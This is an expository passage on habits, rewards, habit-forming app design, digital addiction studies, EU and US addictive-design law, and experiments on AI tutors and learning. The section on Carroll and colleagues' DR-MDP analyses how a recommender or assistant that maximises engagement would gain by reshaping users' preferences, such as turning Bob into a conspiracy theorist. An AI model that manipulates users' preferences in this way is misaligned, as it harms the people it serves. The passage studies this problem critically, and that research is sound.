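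The largest test is a *megastudy*, an experiment that compares many programmes in one population at the same time. In the best-known example, from 2021, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues enrolled 61,293 members of an American gym chain in dozens of four-week digital programmes (*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*). According to Ventura Breeze's *Physical activity*, all the programmes included planned workout times, reminders and tiny rewards, and the researchers tracked visits for ten weeks afterwards. 45% of the programmes significantly raised weekly visits while they ran, by between 9% and 27%. The most effective one gave a small bonus for returning after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks.

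Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, puts the successful programmes' gains at 0.14 to 0.40 extra visits a week, on top of 1.48 in the control group. He argues that the study was too small for its purpose. With so many programmes, each had only about a thousand people, so the study could reliably detect only differences of around 0.32 visits or more. His criticism is mainly about comparing programmes with one another, but it also affects the 8% figure. If a programme's gain shrank to a tenth of a visit after it ended, the study would probably not detect it. When Milkman and colleagues looked only at the programmes that had worked at first, they found some carry-over, similar in proportion to that in earlier research.

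If a gym habit typically takes about six months to form, the four-week programme was probably too short for most members. They had also volunteered to build an exercise habit, so people who didn't want one might have kept even less of the gain.

None of these results shows what kind of change lasted. A man who keeps going to the gym after the money stops may have formed a habit, or he may have found that he enjoys lifting weights and sleeps better afterwards. In the second case, he has formed a preference through his own experience, and the payment only got him to try. Attendance records look the same either way. Asking people how automatic their visits felt, and whether they would still go if a knee injury made swimming a better choice, would help distinguish the two cases.

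### When rewards reduce interest

A promised reward can also make people like an activity less. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973) with nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some children agreed to draw for a "Good Player" certificate, some got the same certificate as a surprise, and some got nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were available again during free play. Children who had been promised the certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing with the pens, compared with 17% for those who had got nothing and 18% for those who had got the surprise.

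The surprise group is important because these children received the same prize for the same activity, but only the children who knew about the prize beforehand had reason to think that they were drawing to get it. Lepper and colleagues called this *overjustification*, meaning that a child who has an obvious outside reason for drawing gives less weight to her enjoyment of it.

In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments. Promising people a tangible reward for doing a task, finishing it or doing it well reduced the time they later chose to spend on it by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Unexpected rewards had no such effect, and praise tended to increase interest. Deci and Ryan argue that people lose interest when a reward makes them feel controlled, and may gain interest when they take it as a sign that they are good at something.

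Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a different conclusion in 1994, when their own meta-analysis found no overall harm from rewards. Deci and colleagues objected that it had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, and that rewards can't reduce interest in a task people never found interesting. In 2001 Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko separated the two kinds of task. They found that rewards made people more willing to do dull tasks, but that tangible rewards reduced interest in interesting tasks when people expected the rewards and the rewards had little to do with how well they performed. The remaining dispute is about rewards for good performance, which Deci and colleagues found harmful and Cameron and colleagues found harmless or helpful.

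Later experiments found the same kind of loss in toddlers and adults. In 2008, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that 20-month-olds who had received a toy for helping an adult later helped less than those who had received praise or nothing. In 2010, Kou Murayama and colleagues had adults play a game of stopping a stopwatch at exactly five seconds. Those paid for each success later played less than the others when free to do as they liked. These studies extend the original finding but are not exact replications. Like much of this research, they used short tasks that gave lasting habits no chance to form.

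The gym trials and the drawing experiment can be reconciled by looking at people's initial interest. Most of the children already loved drawing, whereas the people who gained from Charness and Gneezy's payments had not been going to the gym regularly and probably had little interest to lose. Acland and Levy looked for a loss of existing motivation among their students and found none. Paying someone to start something she finds unpleasant therefore seems much safer than paying her for something she already enjoys.

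The studies also measure different outcomes. Habit research measures whether a response has become automatic, while research on interest measures what people do when they are free to choose. A girl whose parents pay her for each piano practice could come to sit down at five o'clock without a reminder and also like the piano less. Her parents would see only that she practised. When she moved out, she would lose both the routine and the piano, and she would have little reason to look for another piano. Enjoyment also seems to help habits form. Judah (2015) found that repeating a behaviour made it more automatic when people found it pleasant, while believing in its benefits did not have this effect.

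### Habits that serve and habits that bind

Singh and colleagues report that people tend to form stronger habits when they choose the habits themselves. People are also more likely to have a use for a habit they chose. But a chosen habit can stop serving the person, as it did for the runners who freely began a streak and then kept running on injured feet. A habit can also be useful without having been chosen, like the manners and, in Aristotle's view, the first virtues that parents train into their children.

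It is also hard to tell afterwards whether somebody chose a habit. Wood and Rünger describe evidence that when people do something often, they infer that they meant to do it. A man who has checked the news every morning for ten years may say he likes to stay informed, when he has inferred this from the habit. Repetition can thus lead people to approve of a habit even when nobody has manipulated them, so what they said they wanted before the habit formed is better evidence than what they say now.

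Stopping a habit depends less on willpower than one might expect. In a sushi-making computer game described by Carden and Wood (2018), players with strong habits kept following the old recipe even when they wanted to add a new ingredient. Habits also narrow what people consider. People who usually drove or cycled looked at less information about other ways to travel, and prompting them to think harder widened their choices only for a while. The cinema experiment suggests that changing the cue is more reliable. A person who can move the biscuits, take another route home or delete an app is therefore much better able to stop than someone whose cues are controlled by somebody else.

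The hardest feature to judge is whether a habit still responds to its owner's goals. By definition, habits are insensitive to short-term changes in what a person wants, so every habit would fail a test that required it to follow her current wishes. This insensitivity is also much of their value, since a running habit is useful precisely on mornings when she would rather stay in bed. A better test allows some delay before the habit gives way to her goals. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who walks to his usual entrance although he knows that it is closed for renovation. His habit passes this test because, on reaching the entrance, he notices his mistake and heads for another door.

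The closed door made the error obvious, but many habits go wrong with no such clear sign. A cafeteria customer who habitually buys fruit for lunch may start training for a marathon and notice that fruit is no longer enough only when she runs out of energy that afternoon. If she can connect the two and change what she buys, the habit still leaves her in control, even if she keeps reaching for the fruit for another week.

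## Apps designed to form habits

App companies choose their users' cues on purpose and can change them overnight, whereas the cafeteria customer came across her cue more or less by accident, because the fruit had to go somewhere.

### The parts of a habit-forming app

BJ Fogg, a behaviour scientist at Stanford, proposed in *A Behavior Model for Persuasive Design* (2009) that a person acts when she is motivated, able and prompted at the same moment. A runner who wants to train and has her shoes by the door may still stay on the sofa until her phone buzzes. A designer can raise a user's ability by training her or by making the task easier, and Fogg recommends the second because people tend to resist training. An app that opens a lesson with one tap therefore raises the user's ability in Fogg's sense, even though she can't do anything she couldn't do before.

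Nir Eyal, a writer and consultant on product design, described a four-step loop in *Hooked* (2014). A trigger leads to an action, the action brings a reward that varies, and the user then invests something that makes the next round more likely.

At first the trigger is external, usually a notification. Eyal wants designers to work towards internal triggers, so that boredom or loneliness sends the user to the app without one. In 2015 Katarzyna Stawarz and colleagues studied reminders in a four-week trial with 133 people. Reminders helped people repeat a behaviour but hindered it from becoming automatic, whereas tying it to an everyday event made it more automatic. Someone who stretches when she gets a reminder may stop when she deletes the app, but if she stretches after brushing her teeth, she still has her cue. An internal trigger also outlasts the app, but it leaves her with an urge to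 pick up the phone when bored, which is of little use to her.

In the 1950s, the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner found that pigeons given food after an unpredictable number of pecks pecked fast and steadily, and kept pecking long after the food stopped. The learning rule in which each surprise adjusts a stored value suggests one reason varying rewards are so effective. Suppose half the posts in a feed are worth 10 points of pleasure to a user and the rest are worth nothing. Her stored value for opening the feed settles at about 5, so each good post is still a surprise of 5 points, however long she has used the app. A feed that gave her 5 points every time would soon stop surprising her. The varying feed teaches her to keep checking, which is a skill only if what she checks for matters to her.

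An app that counts consecutive days gives users a reason not to miss one, because a missed day ends the streak. Runners who keep streaks learn to fit a run into almost any day, and they could keep that skill without a counter, but the count has no value outside the app.

Investment is what the user stores in the product, such as followers, playlists or a training history. It makes the app more useful to her and harder to leave. How much she keeps after leaving depends on whether her effort also built her own abilities. If she spends an hour on Spanish vocabulary and then deletes the app, she loses her progress bar but keeps what she learned.

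Eyal's ethical test for designers is whether they would use the product themselves and whether it materially improves people's lives. Both questions are worth asking, but they concern the product's aim and result, not how it influences people. A designer could honestly answer yes to both about a streak counter that works mainly by making people afraid of losing their streak.

### Streaks and speaking tests

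Regular use of a language-learning app can be a poor measure of how well someone knows the language. If two people study Spanish for 300 days in a row, one for three minutes a day and the other for thirty, they have the same streak, but the first has practiced for 15 hours and the second for 150. The streak also doesn't show whether a learner struggled through new material or repeated the easiest lesson just before midnight. To find out what either person can do, someone would have to ask them a question in Spanish and have them answer without their phone.

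Companies can measure how much people use a language app much more easily than how well they speak the language, so they tend to optimise use. In 2020 Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles described an algorithm that chose the wording of daily reminders for Duolingo, the language app. It learned from whether people did a lesson after seeing a reminder. Compared with a strong earlier system, it increased the number of daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. These are useful gains for a company with millions of users. More practice may well mean more learning, but the algorithm did not take into account whether the lessons taught people anything.

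University researchers have found that such apps can teach. Shawn Loewen and colleagues (2019) followed nine people who studied Turkish on Duolingo for a semester. Their scores on language tests improved, and those who spent more time on the app tended to improve more. In a larger study by Loewen, Daniel Isbell and Zachary Sporn (2020), students used the app Babbel to learn Spanish for twelve weeks and took a speaking test before and after. About three in five of those who finished rose by at least one level in speaking. This is evidence of capacity because the learners had to produce the language themselves. However, the study had no control group, and 31 of the 85 students who began did not finish, so the result describes only people who kept going.

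Streaks are supposed to keep people from giving up, which is a real problem. When Katharine Nielson gave American government employees language software for self-study at work, most of the volunteers used it little or dropped out. If a streak brings such people back long enough to learn to hold a conversation, it has helped build a capacity, even if it also installs a preference.

Game features in an app can also distract people from learning. For *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, Reza Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2022) read nine years of posts on Duolingo forums and interviewed 15 users. They found people so absorbed in points, leaderboards and other game features that they neglected the language. Forum posts and 15 interviews can't show how common this is. A better test would hide the streak, the count of consecutive days of practice, from a random half of new learners and give everyone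 the same speaking test six months later, including those who had quit. If the group with streaks used the app more but spoke no better, the streak would have benefited the company more than the learners.

### The digital addiction experiment

Heavy use alone doesn't show that people have lost control, since they may like what they are using. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song separated the two possibilities with a randomised experiment on about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

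The researchers offered a random quarter of participants a bonus for reducing their use during one three-week period. The bonus paid $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average, up to $150, which works out to $2.50 for each hour avoided. Participants learned of the bonus three weeks before it began. Separately, a random 60% received a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Most people could postpone a limit when they reached it, but many had to wait several minutes first.

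The bonus cut use of the apps by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using the apps less also weakened people's urge to use them. In the three weeks after the payments ended, people who had received the bonus still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less.

The time limits showed that many people were using the apps more than they wanted to. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% still had limits tight enough to restrict their use in the last weeks of the experiment. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and people would give up $4.20 on average to keep it for three weeks. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone.

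Allcott and colleagues define addiction as habit combined with a lack of self-control, and their model has one equation for each. Habit works through a stock of past use:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here x is the time a person spends on the apps in a period, s is the stock she brings into that period, and ρ is the share that carries over to the next. Self-control enters as a temptation, γ. When the moment comes, she chooses as if every hour on the apps were worth γ dollars more than she thought it was in advance. In the simplest version of the model, in which she ignores the effect on her future habits, her use is:

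x = (ξ + ζs + γ − p) / b

The symbol ξ stands for the general appeal of the apps, ζ for how much past use adds to it, p for the price of an hour, and b for how quickly another hour loses its appeal as use goes up.

In the experiment, a price of $2.50 reduced use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so b is 2.50 / 0.93 ≈ 2.68. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours, in their first three weeks. If the limits removed all of the temptation and nothing else, γ is 2.68 × 0.405 ≈ $1.09 an hour.

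Habit then multiplies the effect of temptation, because an hour of use that she did not plan makes the next hour more appealing. If use stays steady, the stock settles at ρx / (1 − ρ), and removing temptation for good would reduce use by:

γ / (b − ζρ / (1 − ρ))

With the estimates ρ ≈ 0.30 and ζ ≈ 3.1, this gives 1.09 / (2.68 − 1.33) ≈ 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes a day. The researchers attribute this portion, 31% of the original 153 minutes, to self-control problems. Without habit, the same temptation would account for only 24 minutes.

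The 31% is a calculated long-run figure, while the experiment directly measured a fall of 16%. The model also implies that the effect of the limits should grow as old habits fade, but the measured effect shrank slightly. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys had walked them through setting limits that matched the use they called ideal. However, most of the researchers' alternative assumptions produced a higher figure than 31%. Brookings' *Digital addiction*, which presents the researchers' policy brief of June 2026, puts the share at about one-third of social media use, although that total includes web browsers.

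By the same estimate, more than two-thirds of the time doesn't come from self-control problems. At the start of the study, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Allcott and colleagues point out that past use can make an app more valuable because a person has learned how to use it or made friends there.

Knowing about the habit seems to have helped people very little. Participants predicted almost exactly how much the bonus would reduce their use, and they correctly expected the effect to last. If they had acted on this, they would have started cutting down early to make the bonus easier to earn. Their cut in the last part of the waiting period was only 12% of what the model predicts for someone who takes full account of habit. Teaching people how apps form habits would probably change their use less than a limit that takes a day to lift.

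### When the system can change the score

For each minute by which the bonus reduced use, use remained about a third of a minute lower over the following three weeks. If increases persist as this reduction did, an app that gets an extra hour of use today will also get part of an hour next month without doing anything more. A system designed to maximize total use would therefore do better by increasing users' desire for the app as well as satisfying the desire they already have.

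Carroll and colleagues, whose assistant soothed Alice out of her diet, give this problem a mathematical form. Engineers usually describe an AI system's choices with a *Markov decision process*, which consists of possible situations, actions, rules for how actions change the situation, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. A *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, lets the person's own scoring change as well:

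M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, each including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ is the score she would give a step when in state of mind θ. The transition rule T gives the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind, so an action can change both the world and the person judging it.

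The main example is Bob, who at first doesn't want conspiracy videos. At each step, the system can show him one or do nothing. A video makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores a video at −100 in his natural state and at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing scores 0.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, which is roughly what a recommender does when it maximises clicks over time. If it shows him a video at every one of H steps, its total is:

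−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

With two steps the total is 0, the same as for doing nothing. With three it is 100, and with thirty it is 2,800. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, because the system loses points only once, when he objects, and gains them at every later step from his new enthusiasm. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a system can make one irreversible change to a person's preferences, and its average score per step afterwards would be higher than any it could reach without the change, then the change is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

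A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it creates other problems. A system that optimizes only for the next step will recommend clickbait, because the click comes immediately and the user's disappointment comes later. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A system with a very short horizon also can't plan anything whose benefits come later, such as teaching a difficult concept.

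The result is about incentives. It doesn't show that any particular app has changed what its users want, or that its developers used a training method that could discover how to change it.

### Whose preferences should count?

Scoring everything by the preferences the person had at the start works if Bob starts in his natural state, because the system then leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first measures his preferences, it will permanently score every video at +100. If he loses interest by chance, the best policy under his old preferences is to show him another video to restore his interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Measuring his preferences again every few months may not help, because the system has kept him in a state in which he asks for more of the same.

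Following a person's initial preferences can also alienate them from their own life. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant pushes him into a poet's life, which he then dislikes. By his original standard, the assistant should keep encouraging him however miserable he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement the system tries to satisfy.

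| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please. |
| **Final reward** | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so it can pay to change her even with a one-step horizon. |
| **Initial reward** | The person's at the start | It can lock her preferences in, or make her unhappy for the sake of an old goal. |
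| **Natural shifts reward** | That of the person she would have become without the system | The system can't help her do better than that, and may still push her off course. |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | The person's at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often the system may do nothing at all. |
| **Myopic reward** | The person's now, one step ahead | It allows clickbait and rules out useful planning. |
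| **Privileged reward** | That of one set of preferences treated as correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still lead her away from it. |
| **ParetoUD** | That of every version of her that could come about | A single version's objection can rule out everything except doing nothing. |

The last objective, ParetoUD, comes closest to a rule for acceptable influence. It permits a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system, and among those policies it picks one that no other improves on for every version. Teaching Spanish might pass, since the beginner and the fluent speaker she becomes could both be glad of the lessons. Making her anxious about a streak would fail if the beginner objected. But the lessons would also fail if any version of her that could result regretted the time they took. In Bob's case nothing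 passes except leaving him alone, which seems right, but the objective would be just as restrictive about a change that most people would welcome.

The examples are tiny, and they show that each objective can fail, not how often it would. Better mathematics may not solve the problem. If the conspiracy videos were replaced with concerts by a composer Bob can't stand at first and later loves, every number could stay the same. Most people would judge the two cases differently because of how the change came about and what it did to him, and the scores include neither. A DR-MDP also gives Bob no way to state a meta-preference directly, because he scores the system's actions and not the change from one state of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a way to do this. It would help with a user who says at the start that an app may teach her but may not make her feel guilty, though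 the designers would still have to decide whether she may later change that answer.

### The law on addictive design

European and American lawmakers have begun to regulate addictive design, mostly without judging whose preferences are authentic. As of December 2026, the broadest European rules are still proposals.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In August 2024, TikTok agreed under the act to withdraw from the EU a programme that gave users points for watching videos, and the European Commission made the promise binding. In February 2026, the Commission said in preliminary findings that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and recommendations broke the law. TikTok called the findings false and said it would contest them.

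On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a wider law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, proposed shortly before it, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

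The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban manipulative interfaces and list some practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Its rules are less strict for features that encourage compulsive use. Services would have to let users switch off any feature that is designed to encourage such use or could reasonably be foreseen to do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). A separate enforcement reform could bring fines of up to 6% of a company's annual global turnover.

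The test in EU consumer law is whether a practice leads people to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The draft clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as such a decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. This clarification may matter as much as the switch, because a company could then break the rules by manipulating someone into scrolling for another hour, even if she buys nothing.

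An off switch respects people who like their streaks and gives others a way to act on their meta-preferences, but it works only if people use it. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves too much to users. The screen-time experiment supports her. Only 5% of its participants had been using an app to limit their phone use, yet most kept binding limits once a survey had taken them through the steps. A switch deep in a settings menu would probably do much less than one that new users must set before they start. It would also do little for people whose wants the app has already changed, since they may see no reason to use it.

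Companies dispute the premise. *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act* summarises TikTok's reply to the Commission's earlier consultation, in which the company preferred the term "persuasive design", argued that the science of digital addiction was still developing, and called screen time alone a poor measure of harm. TikTok has a point about screen time, since the Spanish learner who spends ten times as long on the app as the other may be getting much more out of it. But this argument is weaker as a defence of particular features. A study presented in AK Europa's *Digital Fairness Act* checked Instagram and TikTok against 55 questions and found at least 40 addiction-promoting design elements on each. Counting features doesn't measure how each one affects people, so regulators will need experiments that switch them off one at a time, which the companies are in the best position to run.

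In the United States, much of the law has come from states and courts. The SMART Act, a 2019 Senate bill, would have banned infinite scroll and autoplay and set a default limit of 30 minutes a day on social media, but Congress did not pass it. In 2024, California and New York each passed a law that restricts "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Both laws target feeds that select posts using information about the user, so they would not apply to a streak counter in a language app. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let the restrictions on feeds stand while the case continued but blocked a rule about hiding like counts.

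Private lawsuits have gone further, because they can treat an app's design as a defective product. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Both companies rejected the verdict, and Google argued that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. The verdict gives companies a financial reason to find out how their designs affect children, which measures of engagement don't show. It doesn't bind other courts or define which features are unlawful.

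## What students learn with AI tutors

A pupil who gets nine out of ten problems right with an AI tutor's help may understand all nine or none of them, because the score reflects what she and the tutor can do together. As with a language app, only an unassisted test shows what she has learned.

Studies of what students learn with AI tutors have produced conflicting results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, pooled 14 studies by other teams and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. In some trials, though, students who had used AI did worse than students who had never had it.

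### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known warning comes from a trial in Turkish high-school maths classes, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. The trial used GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced, so the result is partly out of date. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Christensen and Donohue, 2024), a student project that simulates the trial, describes its design. Nearly 1,000 pupils in 50 classrooms practised in four 90-minute sessions. Some had only their textbooks, some also had an ordinary GPT-4 chat window, and some had a version that gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

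*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary AI chat window raised pupils' practice scores by 48% but lowered their exam scores by 17%, compared with textbooks. If pupils with textbooks averaged 60 on the exam, pupils with the chat window would average about 50. A version with hints also raised practice scores but had no significant effect on exam scores. The hints seem to have prevented the harm without teaching pupils more than the textbook did. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked both versions above the textbook.

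### Giving up sooner

AI help may also affect how long people keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, everyone was given 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

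| Unaided problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fractions, first experiment** | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| **Fractions, second experiment** | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| **Reading comprehension** | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably inflated, because the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that filter with the AI's help. In the second experiment, they screened people with a pretest before anyone had AI, and they also gave the control group a sidebar that was later removed. The gap in solving shrank but remained, while the gap in skipping became small enough that chance could explain it.

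Skipping explains only part of the loss. Of the problems they attempted, people who had used AI got roughly 79% right in the second experiment and 83% in the third, compared with 83% and 90% in the control groups. But the control groups had just practised on their own, and most of the AI users had not. The experiments had no group with neither practice nor AI, so we can't tell from them whether using AI made people worse or only deprived them of the benefit of practising, though a student may lose as much either way.

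Persistence is worth measuring separately from skill. A woman who can add fractions but gives up after ten seconds will still fail the problem, and she will also struggle with whatever she tries to learn next. Persistence counts as a capacity if she can persist when she chooses to. The experiments leave some doubt about whether they measured that capacity, because correct answers earned nothing and participants may have skipped problems because they saw no reason to try. Paying people for correct answers on the last three problems would help resolve this. If the gap in skipping then disappeared, the AI would have changed people's willingness to persist but not their ability to.

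Grace Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the drop in persistence. After a dozen instant answers, people may expect problems to take seconds, so ordinary effort feels excessive. They may also never find out what they can do alone, and so give up on problems they could have solved. No one has yet tested either explanation directly. The session lasted about a quarter of an hour and the unaided problems came straight afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would fade by the next morning or build up over years of use.

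### Thirty-five minutes with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result in their own experiment. In spring 2025, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and to write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI and opened ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on those students' screens. Everyone took a short test without help, then returned about a week later for a longer test and a second essay, also without help. Nobody had told them to expect the second test or essay.

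Students with access to AI got 63.5% of the first test right, compared with 56.3% for the others, a difference of 0.28 SD. A week later, they scored 53.9% and the others 50.0%, a difference of 0.21 SD. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the later one would arise about 7% of the time. Graders also rated the AI group's second essays 0.24 SD higher, with similar uncertainty.

The later figures are smaller but more trustworthy, because nobody broke the rules in the second session. During the first test, more students in the AI group broke the rules, and leaving out everyone who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 SD.

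Most students used the full 35 minutes whether or not they had AI, but those with AI spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching.

A trial in Berlin also held study time constant. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes with seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text. A second could question a tutor based on GPT-4 throughout, and a third had to read alone for ten minutes before they could use it. The researchers expected the compulsory reading to help because students would then understand enough to ask better questions.

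On a test straight afterwards, students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD above those who had only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 SD above the text-only group, which could be chance. There is weak evidence that waiting did harm (p = 0.066) and no sign that it helped. Students who had waited sent a burst of long questions as soon as the chat opened, while those who had the tutor throughout turned to it gradually as they read.

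The gains went mainly to students who had done poorly on an earlier test but described themselves as less prone to procrastination and distraction. The tutor could supply missing knowledge, but students seem to have needed self-control to benefit.

### Explaining the work or doing it

How students use an AI may matter more than whether they have one. A research assistant sorted the Middlebury chat logs and found that 61% of the students who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations. Another 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. Students who had it do the work handed in first essays rated 1.5 SD above the control group's, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were 0.14 SD below. Students who asked for explanations gained almost nothing on the first essay but scored 0.24 SD above the control group a week later.

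The contrast is striking, but 9% of the AI users is only six or seven people. The AI users also chose how to use the tool, and those who had it write their essay on carbon capture may not have cared much about the topic to begin with.

Grace Liu and colleagues saw a similar split in their second experiment. In the group that had AI, the 61% who said they mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the unaided problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done equally well on the pretest, which is some evidence that the answer-seekers were not simply weaker or less motivated. But the 37 people who had the AI and reported not using it did best, solving 89%. The control group had also worked unaided and solved 77%, so some of the difference between users must come from differences between the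 people themselves.

Contractor and Reyes use a simple model to explain why the two uses have different effects. A student divides her effort between research, r, and writing, w. Both add to her knowledge, K, and both raise the quality of her essay, Q:

K = ar + bw

Q = w + cK

Here a and b are the knowledge she gains from a unit of each kind of effort, and c is how much her knowledge shows in the essay. Suppose a = b = 1 and c = 0.5, she values a unit of knowledge and a unit of quality at 1 each, and her effort lowers her payoff by (r² + w²)/2. She then does best with r = 1.5 and w = 2.5, which gives her 4 units of knowledge.

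An AI that explains things makes research more productive, so the student does more of it. If the AI raises a to 1.5, her knowledge rises to about 5.9. An AI that writes the essay removes one of her reasons to work, since nothing she does can improve what she hands in. She then works only for the knowledge itself, choosing r = 1 and w = 1, and ends up with 2 units. If she uses the AI for both explaining and writing, she ends up with 3.25 units, less than she would have learned without it. A better tutor could reverse that result. In the model, a student who values knowledge more is less likely to have the AI write the essay.

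Experiments that randomly steer students towards one use are better evidence of cause than comparisons between students who chose. Contractor and Reyes found six. Four raised later test scores:

- Bastani and colleagues' version with hints did so by 0.18 SD compared with the ordinary chat window.
- Gallegos gave learners written guidance, which added 0.22 SD.
- Kreijkes and colleagues required note-taking, which added 0.13 to 0.14 SD.
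- Hou and colleagues had learners follow a structured sequence of prompts, which added 0.78 SD.

The other two studies found no clear benefit to learning. Written guidance from Franco and colleagues led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not raise their exam scores. Bassner and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a tutor that provided scaffolding, meaning temporary help that leaves the learner to do the work, and found no detectable difference in knowledge gains. Steering students away from ready-made answers therefore often helps, but not always. Developers also face the problem of training a model to withhold answers.

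### A tutor that few students opened

The most discouraging recent results come from an ordinary term at the University of Maryland, which asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test its AI study assistant before offering it to the whole campus. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which involved 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add the assistant. It ran on GPT-4o and drew on the instructor's own materials.

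Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others. In a newer version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, the loss across all courses is 0.29 SD and is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

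In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) argues that these results lack face validity because the effects are too large for how little students used the assistant. Only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those did so just once. If the whole effect came from the 15% who opened it, their performance would have had to fall by about 0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD on average, enough to take an average student into the bottom 1%. The same calculation for participation gives an even more implausible drop of 6 SD.

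If the effects are real, they must have reached students in some other way. An instructor who introduces an official assistant may give the impression that AI is welcome, and students could then turn to other AI tools. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that students had such tools. The effects could also be due to chance. The trial had thousands of students but only 30 instructors, and instructors differ in how strictly they mark and how many quizzes they set, so a few strict markers in one group could change that group's average a lot. Final grades are also a poor substitute for an unassisted test, because they often include homework and participation.

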